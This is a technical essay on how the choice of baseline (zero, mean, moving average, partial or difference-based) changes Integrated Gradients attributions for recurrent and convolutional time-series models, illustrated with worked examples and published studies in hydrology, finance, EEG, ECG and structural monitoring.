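A second network predicted the next closing bracket in a string, and IG gave zero attribution everywhere. Hao attributes this to saturation. Under completeness, exact attributions can all be zero only if the network's output is the same for the input and the baseline. A network that has just read an open bracket should not give the same score as it does for the all-zero baseline, so the finite sum probably missed a very short stretch of the path where the output jumps. The completeness check would reveal this error.

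### Whether the credit gathers at late steps

The gradient for an early step contains more factors, so IG may favour recent inputs, but the measurements that suggest this mostly use plain gradients. Ismail and colleagues trained LSTMs on random noise with 100 steps and 100 channels. They added 1 to a block of entries for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so they knew which entries mattered. With the block in steps 30 to 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the examples correctly, but its gradient map scored 0.000 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. With the block in the last 30 steps, accuracy was 100% and the score was 0.019.

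The second score is still very low. An LSTM variant with direct access to all earlier inputs at each step reached 0.124 for the middle block, so the ordinary LSTM's maps were poor for both positions, though slightly better for late steps. The result for a block in the first 30 steps is less informative, because the LSTM's accuracy there was only 53.4% and it had apparently not learned the task.

*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiment with new synthetic data and again found that a conventionally trained LSTM's gradient maps were better when the informative features came late. A training procedure designed to improve such maps removed this bias, so the bias depends on the training as well as the architecture.

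Completeness limits how far these findings carry over to IG. Suppose the block occupies steps 30 to 70 and the baseline is identical to the input except that the block has the opposite sign. An LSTM with 98.6% accuracy would usually predict the other class for this baseline. Entries outside the block equal their baseline values and get zero attribution, so the attributions inside the block must sum to the entire difference in output, however small the gradient at the input is. With a zero baseline, the noise at the late steps also differs from the baseline and can receive part of the attribution. A concentration of IG attributions on recent days may therefore reflect the model, the baseline or both.

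### A constant input held for many steps

A row of average values is an ordinary day, but 365 such rows in succession may take a recurrent model to a state that no real window produces. A constant baseline gives the model the same input at every step, so the model applies the same map each time. According to Pascanu and colleagues, the state of a network that does this settles towards one of possibly several attractors, depending on the starting state, unless the network is chaotic.

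In the three-step model, a constant input of 6 gives the states 6, 9 and 10.5, and more steps would bring the state towards 12. This is harmless because ordinary inputs produce similar values. An LSTM's memory cell, however, can move far outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Suppose that in average weather a cell retains 99% of its content each day and adds 0.1. After 365 days it holds about 9.7, whereas in real years, when seasonal changes both add and subtract, it might stay between −2 and 2. The hyperbolic tangent, which turns cell content into output, is nearly flat at 9.7, so gradients through this cell vanish at the baseline end of the path.

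Constant average weather holds the temperature at one value all year. If that value is below freezing, the year's precipitation accumulates as snow that never melts, and if it is above freezing, no snow forms. A network trained on a snowy basin could not have seen either kind of year in training.

The theory concerns simple recurrent networks, and the numbers for the memory cell are invented. Pascanu and colleagues did not measure how a trained LSTM responds to a constant window. An analyst can measure this for a particular model by running the baseline through it, recording the last hidden and cell states, and comparing them with the range of states from training windows. If the baseline's states lie far outside that range, the output F(x′) is an extrapolation, and every attribution is relative to it.

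Jang and colleagues raise a related objection to the whole path. With a zero baseline, IG shrinks all the time steps together, which preserves the relations between them, so IG never computes gradients for windows in which a past value and a present one no longer fit together. The shrunken windows may also be off-distribution. They instead keep randomly chosen segments of the window at their actual values while the rest shrinks to zero. In deletion tests, mainly on single-layer GRUs, this method scored higher than ordinary IG. This evidence is indirect because they did not examine the hidden states along the path.

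### The initial hidden state

A recurrent model also starts from a hidden state $h_0$, which Pascanu and colleagues describe as set to zero or learned. A model that processes a continuous stream may instead start from the last state of the previous window. In each case, $h_0$ is a second reference alongside the input baseline, and analysts often do not state it.

If the three-step model starts from $h_0 = 8$, one eighth of that remains at the last step, which adds 1 to $h_3$ and raises the output to 144. If the analyst uses the same $h_0$ for the input and the zero baseline, s = 12 and s′ = 1, and the attributions are (13, 52, 78) instead of (11, 44, 66). They sum to 143, which is the output of 144 minus the baseline's output of 1. If the analyst instead treats $h_0$ as a fourth input with a reference value of 0, $h_0$ gets 12 and the steps get (12, 48, 72). Both calculations use the same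 window and baseline, and differ only in how they treat $h_0$.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a GRU-based model that detects bank account takeovers. Freezing the hidden state and explaining only the latest event would leave the history without attributions, and treating the state as one more feature would give the whole history a single number. *TimeSHAP* instead varies events throughout the sequence, using each feature's training average as the replacement at every step. Unlike IG, it estimates Shapley values, which average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. For predictions of fraud, the latest event accounted for 41% of the model's score on average, though this figure is relative to a history of average events. Freezing the state would have hidden the contributions of earlier events.

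The window's baseline and the initial state are not always separate, because a baseline input can return some networks to their initial state. Hao built a second network for the ordered-pair task that jumps between a fixed set of states and clears its cell at each step. A vector of zeros returns this network to its initial state. Replacing one letter with zeros therefore erases the effect of all the letters before it, and the network classifies the rest as if the string began there. To test the attributions, Hao removed the highest-scoring letters until no qualifying pair remained. With IG, this meant removing an average of 47.5% of the string for the counting network, where the best possible result was 42.7%. For the network that resets, it meant removing 94.9%, close to the 96.1% for random removal. The two networks classify every string identically, so a zero baseline can work for one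 recurrent model and fail for another that makes the same predictions.

### Padding and missing-value indicators

Sequences in a dataset often differ in length, and analysts pad the shorter ones with placeholder rows. A placeholder can easily have the same value as a real measurement, as in *Predicting Outcomes in Video Games with Long Short Term Memory Networks* (2024). The two input features record damage to the players, and zero means that neither took any. For a Transformer, which reads all steps together, the researchers padded with −1 and masked those rows. For the LSTM, they padded with zeros because they recorded the true length of each sequence. A zero baseline for this LSTM would represent a round without damage, and its entries would be identical to the padding.

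If a recurrent model reads the padding as ordinary steps, its state keeps changing, and the position of the padding matters. *Sentiment Classification of Food Reviews* (2016), a small text project, put zeros at the front of each review. The author reasoned that padding at the end would put many nearly identical states between the last word and the output, further weakening the gradients. This argument agrees with the product formula, but it is not based on a measured comparison.

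Padding can even have the largest attribution. Suppose the first value in the three-step window is padding, so that x = (0, 8, 6), and the baseline is 7 at every step, the mean of the two real values. The attributions are about (−38.9, 11.1, −22.3), and the padding's is the largest in magnitude. If the baseline keeps the padding at 0 and uses 7 only for the real steps, the attributions are (0, 10.25, −20.5). The baseline should therefore have the same padding as the input, unless the question is about the length of the sequence.

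Missing measurements raise a similar difficulty. Clinical models often receive a value together with an indicator that is 1 if someone took the measurement and 0 if not. If a model multiplies the two, the indicator acts as a gate. For a test result of 10 with an indicator of 1, the baseline (0, 0) gives 5 to each input, while a baseline that sets the result to 0 but keeps the indicator at 1 gives all 10 to the result. Keeping the indicator at 1 therefore hides whatever the model has learned from the fact that a doctor ordered the test. The (0, 0) baseline exposes this, but its path includes fractional indicator values such as 0.5, which never occur in the training data. These consequences follow from the formula, and how much they matter in a trained clinical model has to be measured.

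## Zero and mean baselines

"Zero" and "mean" can each refer to several baselines. A zero baseline can be zero in physical units, such as 0 °C, or zero on the model's input scale after preprocessing. A mean baseline can be an average over the training data, over one calendar date or over the input window itself. The same reading can get attributions of different size and sign depending on which baseline is used.

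### One temperature, four references

Suppose each degree Celsius adds 0.1 mm per day to the predicted discharge, as in the linear example, and the reading for 15 January is 4 °C. The training data average 9 °C over the year and −2 °C on 15 January. The model's 30-day window falls in an unusually mild winter and averages 5 °C.

| Baseline | Reference value | Attribution of the 4 °C reading |
|---|---|---|
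| Physical zero | 0 °C | 0.4 |
| Training mean, or zero after standardisation | 9 °C | −0.5 |
| Mean for 15 January | −2 °C | 0.6 |
| Mean of the window | 5 °C | −0.1 |

All four attributions are correct. The day was above freezing, colder than the average day of the year, warm for mid-January and slightly colder than the mild month around it.

Physical zero depends on the unit if the scale has no natural origin. A baseline of 0 °F (−17.8 °C) raises the attribution to about 2.2, and a baseline of 0 K raises it to 27.7. Precipitation doesn't have this problem, because 0 mm and 0 inches both mean a dry day.

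Many models receive standardised inputs, z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the training data. A zero baseline for z is the training mean. If σ is 8 °C, the reading becomes z = −0.625 and the slope with respect to z is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so the attribution is −0.5, the same as with a 9 °C baseline in the original units. Rescaling a channel does not change its attributions if the baseline represents the same physical state, because the σ in the slope cancels the 1/σ in the difference between the input and the baseline.

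Zero means something different under other preprocessing. If the analyst scales each channel to run from 0 to 1, zero is that channel's lowest value in the training data. If the analyst standardises each window separately, zero is that window's mean. The phrase "zero baseline" is therefore ambiguous unless the preprocessing is also described.

The training mean is a typical value for temperature but not for rain. Suppose 9 mm falls on one day in three and nothing on the others, so the mean is 3 mm, and each millimetre adds 0.2 to the discharge. With the mean baseline, a wet day gets an attribution of 1.2 and a dry day gets −0.6. With a zero baseline, they get 1.8 and 0. A hydrologist who wants to know which storms caused a flood would probably prefer the zero baseline, because the mean baseline also gives every dry day a negative attribution.

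Attributions against a constant mean include seasonal differences. In the table, the reading gets −0.5 against the training mean mostly because January is colder than the rest of the year. The calendar mean removes this effect, and Higgs and colleagues list a climatological mean that varies by day among the possible baselines for dynamical systems. For a recurrent river model, the calendar mean also gives the baseline year a winter and a summer, so snow can accumulate and melt. However, this baseline still has a little rain every day, because averaging over many years smooths out the storms.

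A baseline set to the window's mean differs from window to window. If a heatwave fills the whole window, it raises the baseline along with the readings, and most of its effect moves from the attributions into the baseline output, F(x′). In a linear model with the same slope at every step, a channel's attributions sum to zero whatever its readings are. This baseline suits questions about variation within a window, but attributions for different windows have no common reference.

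Any of these means can be a state that never occurs, which Higgs and colleagues say is common in systems with many variables. They used the mean state as the IG baseline for their Lorenz network and found that none of the three variables had much importance near the centre of the attractor (the region through which the system moves). A baseline near the centre would tend to produce this pattern even if the network were sensitive there, because inputs near the centre differ little from the baseline.

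Choosing a baseline is even harder for categories and angles. If seven channels indicate the day of the week, with a 1 for the current day and 0 for the others, a zero baseline represents no day and a mean baseline sets each channel to about one seventh. *Attribution assignment for deep-generative sequence models enables interpretability analysis using positive-only data* uses an all-zero baseline for an LSTM that reads symbols encoded this way, but acknowledges that this baseline is not a valid encoding of any symbol. For rotation angles, *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* points out that zero can indicate something specific about the physical set-up. Similarly, a wind direction of zero means north, and the arithmetic mean of 350° and 10°, which are both close to north, is 180°, which is south.

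### The hydrology study and its average year

In 2019, Kratzert and colleagues interpreted their river LSTMs using a baseline of 365 rows of zeros, which presumably represented a year of average weather. By their account, hydrologists had previously interpreted only feedforward networks. They concluded that the processes the LSTM had learned matched what hydrologists know of the real system, but they called their analysis qualitative, and indicative rather than exhaustive.

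The baseline constant affects the main finding, the number of past days that influence a prediction, less than it affects the attributions, because the researchers derived that number from day-to-day changes of more than 0.002 in the summed attribution. If two neighbouring days have nearly the same average slope, w, then with a constant reference c their attributions are approximately $w(x_t - c)$ and $w(x_{t-1} - c)$. When we subtract them, c cancels, leaving $w(x_t - x_{t-1})$. The baseline still affects w through the path, so using a year of constant average weather as the baseline could distort the count if it puts the LSTM in unusual states.

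The choice of baseline could matter more for their attributions to the snow-tracking memory cell. The dataset had no snow observations, so they picked this cell by its correlation with the snow in an established hydrological model. For one test window, precipitation had the largest positive attributions to this cell. Solar radiation had negative attributions, which they read as a possible sign of sublimation, the loss of snow directly to the air. These influences appeared only at temperatures around or below freezing.

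That reading of solar radiation works if the zero baseline means darkness. Radiation is then above the baseline, so a negative attribution means a negative average slope along the path, and more sun reduces the snow. If zero instead means average radiation, most winter days are below the baseline. On those days, a negative attribution means a positive average slope, so more sun would raise the cell's value. The sign of an attribution shows the direction of an input's effect only together with the sign of the input's difference from the baseline. For this cell, the negative attributions alone are weak evidence that the LSTM learned sublimation.

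Kratzert and colleagues used a single baseline. A brief search found no later LSTM or GRU study that compares zero and mean baselines on the same trained model, although one may exist. *Investigating explainablity methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data* (Freeborough, 2022) compares a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU, but uses a trailing average as the IG baseline for all three.

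*Stock health analysis and forecasting using risk-adjusted metrics* applies IG to an LSTM that reads 36 daily stock returns, with a baseline of zero returns. Using the mean instead would probably matter little here, because the average daily return is tiny compared with the daily variation. Averaged over 500 windows, the absolute attributions were concentrated in the last eight trading days. Returns are, on average, about equally large at every position in the window, so differences from the baseline cannot explain much of this concentration. The model's gradients must have been larger at late steps, at least along paths from a flat sequence. A mean baseline would share the zero baseline's weakness of being an unrealistic input, because it is unusual for a traded stock's price to stay flat for 36 days.

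### Comparisons on other architectures

*Integrated Gradients in Finance*, a student poster by Chen and Chen, compared several baselines on a convolutional network and a Transformer. Both models predicted the return of one stock portfolio from five factors, such as the return of the whole market, using 738 months of data from 1963 to 2024. Changing the baseline could reverse the sign of a factor's attribution or change the ranking of the factors. Using each factor's minimum as the baseline biased the attributions upwards, and using its maximum biased them downwards.

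For the convolutional network, they judged zero, mean and random baselines more reliable than the extremes. For the Transformer, they preferred the minimum because it kept the direction of each factor's influence the same across market periods. This consistency is partly mechanical, because no input is below the minimum. The difference from the baseline is therefore never negative, and each attribution has the sign of the average slope. With a mean baseline, a factor's attribution changes sign when the factor moves from above average to below average, even if the slope is constant. That change is correct if the attributions are meant to explain departures from the average, so sign stability is a poor reason for choosing between these baselines.

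### Pressure sensors on a damaged beam

*Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, by Franz, Duthé and colleagues, provides a more informative comparison. It explains the predictions of convolutional networks that detect damage in a beam from the air pressure on an airfoil mounted on it in a wind tunnel. The researchers sawed into the beam near its support, to depths of 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% and 50% of its width. These four damage levels, the undamaged beam and an undamaged beam with an added mass made up six classes. A motor shook the beam while 37 working sensors recorded the pressure 100 times a second. Each window covered 1.5 seconds, or 150 steps.

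They trained separate networks for two angles between the airfoil and the airflow, 0° and 8°. Test accuracy averaged 91.6% at 0° and 89.2% at 8°. They then computed IG with 200 steps for validation windows that the networks had classified correctly.

Each reading can be written as the sum of a level and a fluctuation, $x_{t,d} = m_d + u_{t,d}$, where $m_d$ is the sensor's mean over the window. The zero baseline removes both parts, the offset-removed baseline keeps only $u_{t,d}$, and the channel-mean baseline keeps only $m_d$. Franz and colleagues also ran the original networks on the baselines and trained new networks on the two that contain information. In the table, pairs of percentages are for 0° and 8°, and a channel sum is the sum of one sensor's attributions over the 150 steps.

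| Baseline | Difference x − x′ | Channel sums | Original network's accuracy on the baseline | Accuracy after retraining on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | level and fluctuation | about −2 to 2 | 16.7%, 16.7% | not possible |
| Offset removed | level | about −2 to 2 | 16.7%, 16.7% | 47.4%, 34.8% |
| Channel mean | fluctuation | mostly −0.5 to 0.5 | 50.4%, 62.0% | 86.5%, 83.7% |

At 0°, the zero baseline concentrated the attributions in sensors 9 to 17 and 23 to 29, with the largest at sensors 14 to 16, near the front edge of the airfoil. In the window the researchers show in detail, sensors 15 and 16 had three bursts of mostly positive attribution, and sensor 14 had four mostly negative bursts. The offset-removed baseline gave a similar map. With the channel means, the attributions spread over sensors 11 to 26 and scattered across single time steps, and the highest sums moved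 to sensors 13, 16 and 17. At 8°, the maps for the zero and offset-removed baselines varied much less over time.

The channel-mean baseline still contains the pressure levels, and from these alone the original networks identified the right class in half or more of the test windows. Attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), so their total is small when F(x′) is already close to F(x). Small attributions in the channel-mean map can therefore mean that the baseline already contains the signal, rather than that no sensor mattered much. Franz and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and the retraining supports it, since a feedforward network that received only the 37 means reached accuracies of 86.5% and 83.7%.

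The 16.7% accuracy for the zero baseline is uninformative about the networks, because every zero window is the same input. A network assigns all of them to the same class and is right for one window in six. The result for the offset-removed baseline is informative, because those windows differ from one another. A new network trained on them reached 47.4% at 0°, so the fluctuations contain information about the damage. The original network either had not learned to use this information or could not use it without the levels, which were present in every window it was trained on.

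The similarity between the zero and offset-removed maps has a simple explanation in the linear case. There, the attributions for the zero baseline are exactly the sum of the other two sets, since

$$w_{t,d}\,x_{t,d} = w_{t,d}\,m_d + w_{t,d}\,u_{t,d}.$$

If a sensor's level is much larger than its fluctuations, the first term dominates and the zero-baseline map resembles the offset-removed one. This is only an approximation because the networks are nonlinear, but it fits the pattern of the results.

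Subtracting the offset-removed baseline from the window leaves $m_d$, which is the same at all 150 steps, so any pattern over time in the resulting attribution map comes from the gradients alone. Franz and colleagues took the bursts at 0° as evidence that the network relies on recurring patterns rather than simple mean levels. More precisely, the bursts show that the network's sensitivity to the level changes with the fluctuations around it, because only the level changes along the integration path. The map attributes nothing to the fluctuations themselves, and it favours sensors with large offsets. Franz and colleagues acknowledge that small offsets may be why the sensors at the back edge received so little attribution.

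With the channel-mean baseline, the difference $u_{t,d}$ changes sign whenever the pressure crosses its mean, so the attributions can change sign from step to step even if the gradient is smooth. Franz and colleagues also attribute the scatter to the baseline because, they argue, relevant physical processes should last longer than one time step.

The sums also hide some cancellation between channels. Franz and colleagues define F as a class probability, so the attributions of all 37 channels cannot add up to more than 1. If one channel has a sum of 2, the others must add up to −1 or less. That channel's share of the prediction would be over 200%.

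The meaning of zero is uncertain in this study. Franz and colleagues describe the zero baseline as ambient pressure, with no airflow or vibration, but they standardised each window before passing it to the network. They cannot have standardised each sensor separately, because every channel mean would then be zero and would not identify the damage. If they standardised over all sensors together and inserted the zeros afterwards, the baseline sets every sensor to that window's average pressure, which is a different physical state from still air.

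These results concern convolutional networks that average their features over time before classifying. A recurrent model could respond differently to 150 steps of constant pressure. Franz and colleagues' test also works unchanged for recurrent models, since an analyst can run any classifier on its baselines and count how often it still predicts the correct class.

### Zero and noise in brain recordings

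In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid compared a zero baseline with Gaussian noise matched to the training data. Their convolutional network distinguished 70 patients with depression from 70 healthy people using EEG recorded at 19 points on the scalp. Its inputs were two-second windows of 400 time steps, and it classified 91.4% of the participants correctly in five-fold cross-validation. The researchers computed IG with 100 integration steps for 4,000 correctly classified test windows.

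They ranked the 19 channels by attribution under each baseline. They measured agreement between the full rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, and overlap among the top one, three and five channels with the Jaccard index. They describe the tau values as consistently high across the five folds and conclude that the main patterns were reasonably stable. They plot these values but don't state them in the text. The tau of 0.93 in the text measures agreement between IG and Grad-CAM, another attribution method, rather than between the two baselines. They also describe the baselines inconsistently, referring in their results to subject-specific baselines instead of Gaussian noise.

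Even a very high tau would be weak evidence here. The researchers standardised each channel with its training mean and variance, so the noise varies around zero and the two baselines have the same average. They also took absolute values and averaged them over time before ranking the channels. If the network were linear and the signals Gaussian, replacing zero with independent noise would double the variance of each difference from the baseline. This would multiply every channel's average absolute attribution by √2, so the ranking could not change. The real network is nonlinear, so agreement is somewhat informative, but the comparison would hide changes in sign and timing. Šarčević and Frid did look at attributions over time and found them comparatively unstable across folds and subjects.

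### Whether zero is a natural origin

The general argument for a zero baseline comes from images. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) observe that descriptions usually have an unstated reference. People give a car's speed relative to the ground and describe a picture's contents relative to a black picture. They argue that both people and networks understand an image through its pixel values, whose implicit reference is 0. An all-zero input is therefore the reasonable default when the aim is to explain the input itself.

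Unlike Sundararajan and colleagues, Cui and Fan do not require the output at the baseline to be near zero. An object detector that receives a black image still produces boxes and class scores, so an analyst can rarely make both the input and the output neutral. Cui and Fan therefore fix the baseline input, accept whatever output it gives, and explain the difference between that output and the output for the actual input. They also let the user choose any other image as the baseline for a different comparison.

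The argument from images carries over well to time series in its claim that attributions explain a difference from a baseline, but less well in its choice of zero as that baseline. A pixel value of zero means no light, just as 0 mm means no rain, but 0 °C does not mark the absence of anything. Even for images, many networks subtract the average colour from the input first, so a vector of zeros represents a uniform image of the average colour, and black becomes a vector of negative values.

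In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie point out that no physiological condition makes every sample of an electrocardiogram (ECG) zero, even though the signal takes the value of zero volts many times in each heartbeat. They prefer the resting ECG as a baseline, shifted to line up with the heartbeats in the window, because cardiologists compare a recording with a normal one.

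Zero baselines are still in use. *CardioLoom* (2026), which presents a general-purpose ECG model, compares each recording with an all-zero ECG. The researchers assembled 149 examples for 13 diagnostic categories, keeping an example only if the sum of its attributions was within 15% of the change in score. This check limits only the numerical error. The model's score for a flat line may be an extrapolation, or it may reflect recordings with a detached electrode if the training data included any.

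A baseline need not be a living patient, as Cui and Fan could reply, since the attributions correctly divide the difference from a flat line. But some diagnoses depend on something missing. Getnet and colleagues give the example of an absent P wave, the small bump before each main spike. Where the wave is missing, the trace can be close to zero, so those samples get almost no attribution with a zero baseline, even if the model relies on the absence. If the baseline is a normal heartbeat, the same samples differ from it and can receive credit.

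## Moving averages and other baselines that vary over time

A constant baseline removes both a channel's level and its movement over time. To keep some of that movement, an analyst can use a baseline that varies from step to step. The simplest is a smoothed copy of the input window.

### Trailing and centred averages

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, write out both kinds of moving average. For one channel,

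$$x'_t = \frac{1}{W+1}\sum_{k=0}^{W} x_{t-k} \;\;\text{(trailing)}, \qquad x'_t = \frac{1}{2W+1}\sum_{k=-W}^{W} x_{t+k} \;\;\text{(centred)}.$$

The length w is the number of values in each average, including the current one, and equals W + 1 or 2W + 1. With w = 1, the baseline equals the input and every attribution is zero. If every average covers the whole window, the baseline is the window mean described in the previous section.

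Some neighbours are missing near the ends of the window, and counting them as zeros creates false differences. If the temperature is 20 °C throughout, a centred seven-hour average has only four real values at the last hour and comes to 11.4 °C, so the last reading appears to be 8.6 °C above its surroundings. Averaging only the available values avoids this, but a centred average then becomes a trailing one at the last step. For a channel that rises by one unit per step, a centred average with w = 25 leaves a difference of 0 in the middle of the window and 6 at the last step. In a recurrent model, this artefact falls on the step nearest the output.

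A trailing average lacks data at the start of the window, but earlier records can usually fill the gap. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend a trailing average for forecasting because future values are unknown at the time of the forecast. An analyst could later complete a centred average with values recorded after the window, but the baseline would then contain information that was not available to the model.

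Both kinds of average follow slow movement, so it receives little or no attribution. Suppose three weeks of steady warming melt the snow in the river model's basin. A centred average reproduces the warming exactly, except at the edges, so there is no difference to attribute. A trailing average reproduces it with a delay of (w − 1)/2 steps, so every reading exceeds its baseline by the same small amount. The rest of the warming's effect on the prediction is included in the baseline output, F(x′).

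A moving average also eventually absorbs a sudden change that lasts. If a patient's temperature jumps from 37 to 39 °C and stays there, the reading exceeds a trailing seven-hour average by 1.7 °C in the first hour and equals it from the seventh hour on, so a two-day fever receives attribution only for its first six hours. A centred average starts to rise three hours before the fever, so the last normal reading is 0.9 °C below its baseline and can get a sizeable attribution even though the fever has not begun.

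Moving averages depart from the original advice of Sundararajan and colleagues, who wanted a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal. A smoothed window keeps the level and the trend, and its score can be as high as the input's. An analyst who also wants attributions for the slow part can compute IG twice, from the window mean to the smoothed window and from the smoothed window to the input. By completeness, the two sets of attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the window mean. In the three-step model with the squared output, all of that difference, 10.75, would go to the slow part.

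### What remains of a daily cycle

The effect of the averaging length is easiest to calculate for a regular cycle. Take hourly temperatures that rise and fall by 5 °C around the daily average, with the peak at 15:00. Away from the window's edges, a centred average of length w gives a cycle with the same timing, multiplied by

$$A(w) = \frac{\sin(\pi w/24)}{w\,\sin(\pi/24)}.$$

For w = 7 this factor is 0.87, so the difference x − x′ keeps 13% of the cycle. For w = 25 the factor is −0.04, because the average covers one day plus an extra hour. This leaves a faint inverted cycle in the baseline, and subtracting it makes the cycle in x − x′ 104% of its original size.

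A trailing average has the same factor but also lags by (w − 1)/2 hours. With w = 7 the lag is three hours, or 45° of the cycle, and the size of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1 + A^2 - 2A\cos 45^\circ} \approx 0.73.$$

| Length w (hours) | Share of the cycle left in x − x′, centred | Share left, trailing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 2% | 26% |
| 7 | 13% | 73% |
| 13 | 42% | 116% |
| 25 | 104% | 96% |

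The lag also makes the difference between the temperature and a trailing seven-hour average peak at about 11:00, four hours before the temperature does. At 19:00 the temperature is 2.5 °C above the daily average. It is 0.3 °C above a centred seven-hour average and 2.6 °C above a centred 25-hour average, but 1.7 °C below a trailing seven-hour average, because the afternoon was warmer. If the model's slope is positive, the 19:00 reading gets a positive attribution with either centred baseline and a negative one with the trailing baseline.

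These figures describe only the factor x − x′. An attribution multiplies this factor by the average slope along the path, which also changes with the baseline. On the path from the centred seven-hour average, the daily cycle grows from 87% to 100% of its real size, while on the path from the 25-hour average it grows from almost nothing. If one of an LSTM's gates opens when the daily swing reaches half its usual size, it opens partway along the path from the 25-hour average but is already open at the start of the path from the seven-hour average. So although x − x′ is about eight times as large for the 25-hour average, the ratio of the attributions could be quite different.

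### Evidence from masks

A limited search found no experiment on a recurrent model that compares IG attributions between moving-average baselines of different window lengths, or between a moving average and a constant baseline. Freeborough's financial study used a trailing average for all three of its recurrent networks, so it provides no comparison with other baselines. The closest evidence comes from methods that use moving averages in a different way.

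Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, gives every entry of the window a mask value m between 0 and 1 and replaces the entry with

$$m\,x_{t,d} + (1 - m)\,x'_{t,d},$$

where x′ is a moving average. If every m had the same value α, this would be exactly the point at α on the IG path. Dynamask instead fits a separate m for each entry, so that the prediction stays close to the original while only a chosen fraction of the entries keep their real values. A mask value near 1 means that the model needs the actual reading. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) applies the trailing version to hospital data, where a value near 0 means that the average of the preceding readings would do as well. A steady fever could therefore get a low mask value even if the model relies on it.

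Crabbé and van der Schaar chose local averages to capture local changes. Their example is a simple trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak, which it can detect only from three consecutive prices. A moving average flattens the peak while keeping the general price level, so it seems the right comparison for such a model.

Local averages do less well with patterns that repeat. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) gives the example of a series with regular spikes followed by a larger one. A model would probably respond only to the larger spike. But smoothing away an ordinary spike changes the input a lot, so a method could wrongly rate that spike as important. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike, which a local average cannot supply. A longer average can include more distant values, but Enguehard notes that it is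 unclear how to choose the length or how this would handle long-term patterns.

A simple remedy for a known cycle is to use the value from one period earlier as the baseline. For hourly data with a daily cycle, this is $x'_t = x_{t-24}$. If the cycle repeats exactly, the input equals the baseline, so only departures from the previous day's values can receive attribution. Enguehard's more general solution uses a second neural network, a bidirectional GRU, to learn the replacement values together with the mask.

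Enguehard tested this on a one-layer GRU with 1,000 synthetic series of 200 steps, whose relevant entries were known. Learned replacements scored 0.885 for precision (the share of highlighted entries that were relevant) and 0.781 for recall (the share of relevant entries that were highlighted). Dynamask scored 0.711 and 0.763, and IG scored 0.918 and 0.454. This is weak evidence against moving averages, because the two mask methods also differ in how they limit the size of the mask, and the synthetic series are random draws without the regular spikes that motivated the idea. The training objective also pulls the learned replacements towards zero, so some of their advantage may come from replacing entries with zeros.

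### Crediting changes instead of values

An analyst can also describe the series by its changes instead of smoothing the baseline. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2025) argues that the absence of a feature is not well defined for time series, and that in some series "nothing happening" means a flat line rather than a line at zero. Rezaei and Liu convert the window into its first value followed by the step-to-step differences, and put a layer in front of the trained model that converts these back. The analyst can then use any attribution method to attribute the model's output to the changes, without retraining the model.

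Applying IG to a series' first value and successive differences, instead of to its readings, divides the credit differently but keeps the same zero baseline. If the first value and all the differences are zero, the reconstructed series is zero everywhere, and the path to the input is also the same. Suppose a model adds up four readings, 10, 12, 12 and 15, to predict 49. With a zero baseline, ordinary IG attributes 10, 12, 12 and 15 to the readings. IG on the first value and differences attributes 40 to the starting level of 10, because it affects all four readings, and 6 to the rise of 2, because it affects three. The flat step gets 0 and the last rise gets 3.

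In a recurrent model, the attribution of 40 at the first step of the window can be mistaken for long memory, although it only reflects the general level of the series. If the analyst keeps the first value at 10 in the baseline, the baseline becomes a series that stays at 10, and the attributions become 0, 6, 0 and 3. These attributions measure the effect of the later changes.

Rezaei and Liu illustrate the benefit with a synthetic series in which large, slow swings hide a small distinctive pattern. A method that removes parts of the input failed to locate the pattern in the original series but found it in the differences. They used two types of convolutional network, so how well this works for an LSTM is still unknown.

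### Keeping part of the window real

A baseline can also differ from the input in only part of the window. *Temporal Integrated Gradients*, a method in the software library *Time Interpret* (2023), is the most extreme version of this. To compute the attributions for step t, it cuts the series off after t, keeps all earlier steps at their actual values, and moves only the last row from its baseline value to its actual value.

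For a recurrent model, this method fixes the hidden state that enters step t and explains only the latest update. Each step's attributions concern the model's output at that step. In the river model, January's snowfall would get credit for its effect on January's output but none for its effect on the discharge in May. The method assumes that an input's immediate effect is the one of interest.

TIMING, the method of Jang and colleagues, keeps random stretches of the series instead. The calculation for one window goes as follows:

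1. Choose a number of random segments, each a run of consecutive steps in one channel.
2. Keep the entries in these segments at their real values, and multiply all the others by α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the output for this mixed window.
4. Repeat with new segments for each value of α along the path.
5. For each entry, average the gradients from the draws in which that entry was being scaled, and multiply the average by the entry's value.

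In principle, the analyst should run IG in full for many sets of segments and average the results. Jang and colleagues show that the average over segments and the integral over α can be taken in either order, so an estimate needs only one new set of segments for each point on the path. This takes about as much computation as ordinary IG.

Their hospital data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Each window had 48 hours and 32 variables, and the default was 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours. If the segment lengths and positions are drawn uniformly at random, as the published algorithm suggests, an hour in the middle of the window keeps its real values in about 73% of draws, but the first and last hours each do so in only about 16%. This is because a segment of a given length can usually cover the middle from many starting points but can reach the last hour from only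 one. The values in the final hours, which are closest to a recurrent model's output, therefore mostly shrink towards zero, as in ordinary IG.

The method was tested on a one-layer GRU with 200 hidden units that predicted death in hospital. The score comes from a deletion test in which higher is better.

| Method | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| IG with a zero baseline | 0.342 | 0.021 |
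| Random single entries kept | 0.350 to 0.354 | 0.022 |
| TIMING, random segments kept | 0.366 | 0.021 |

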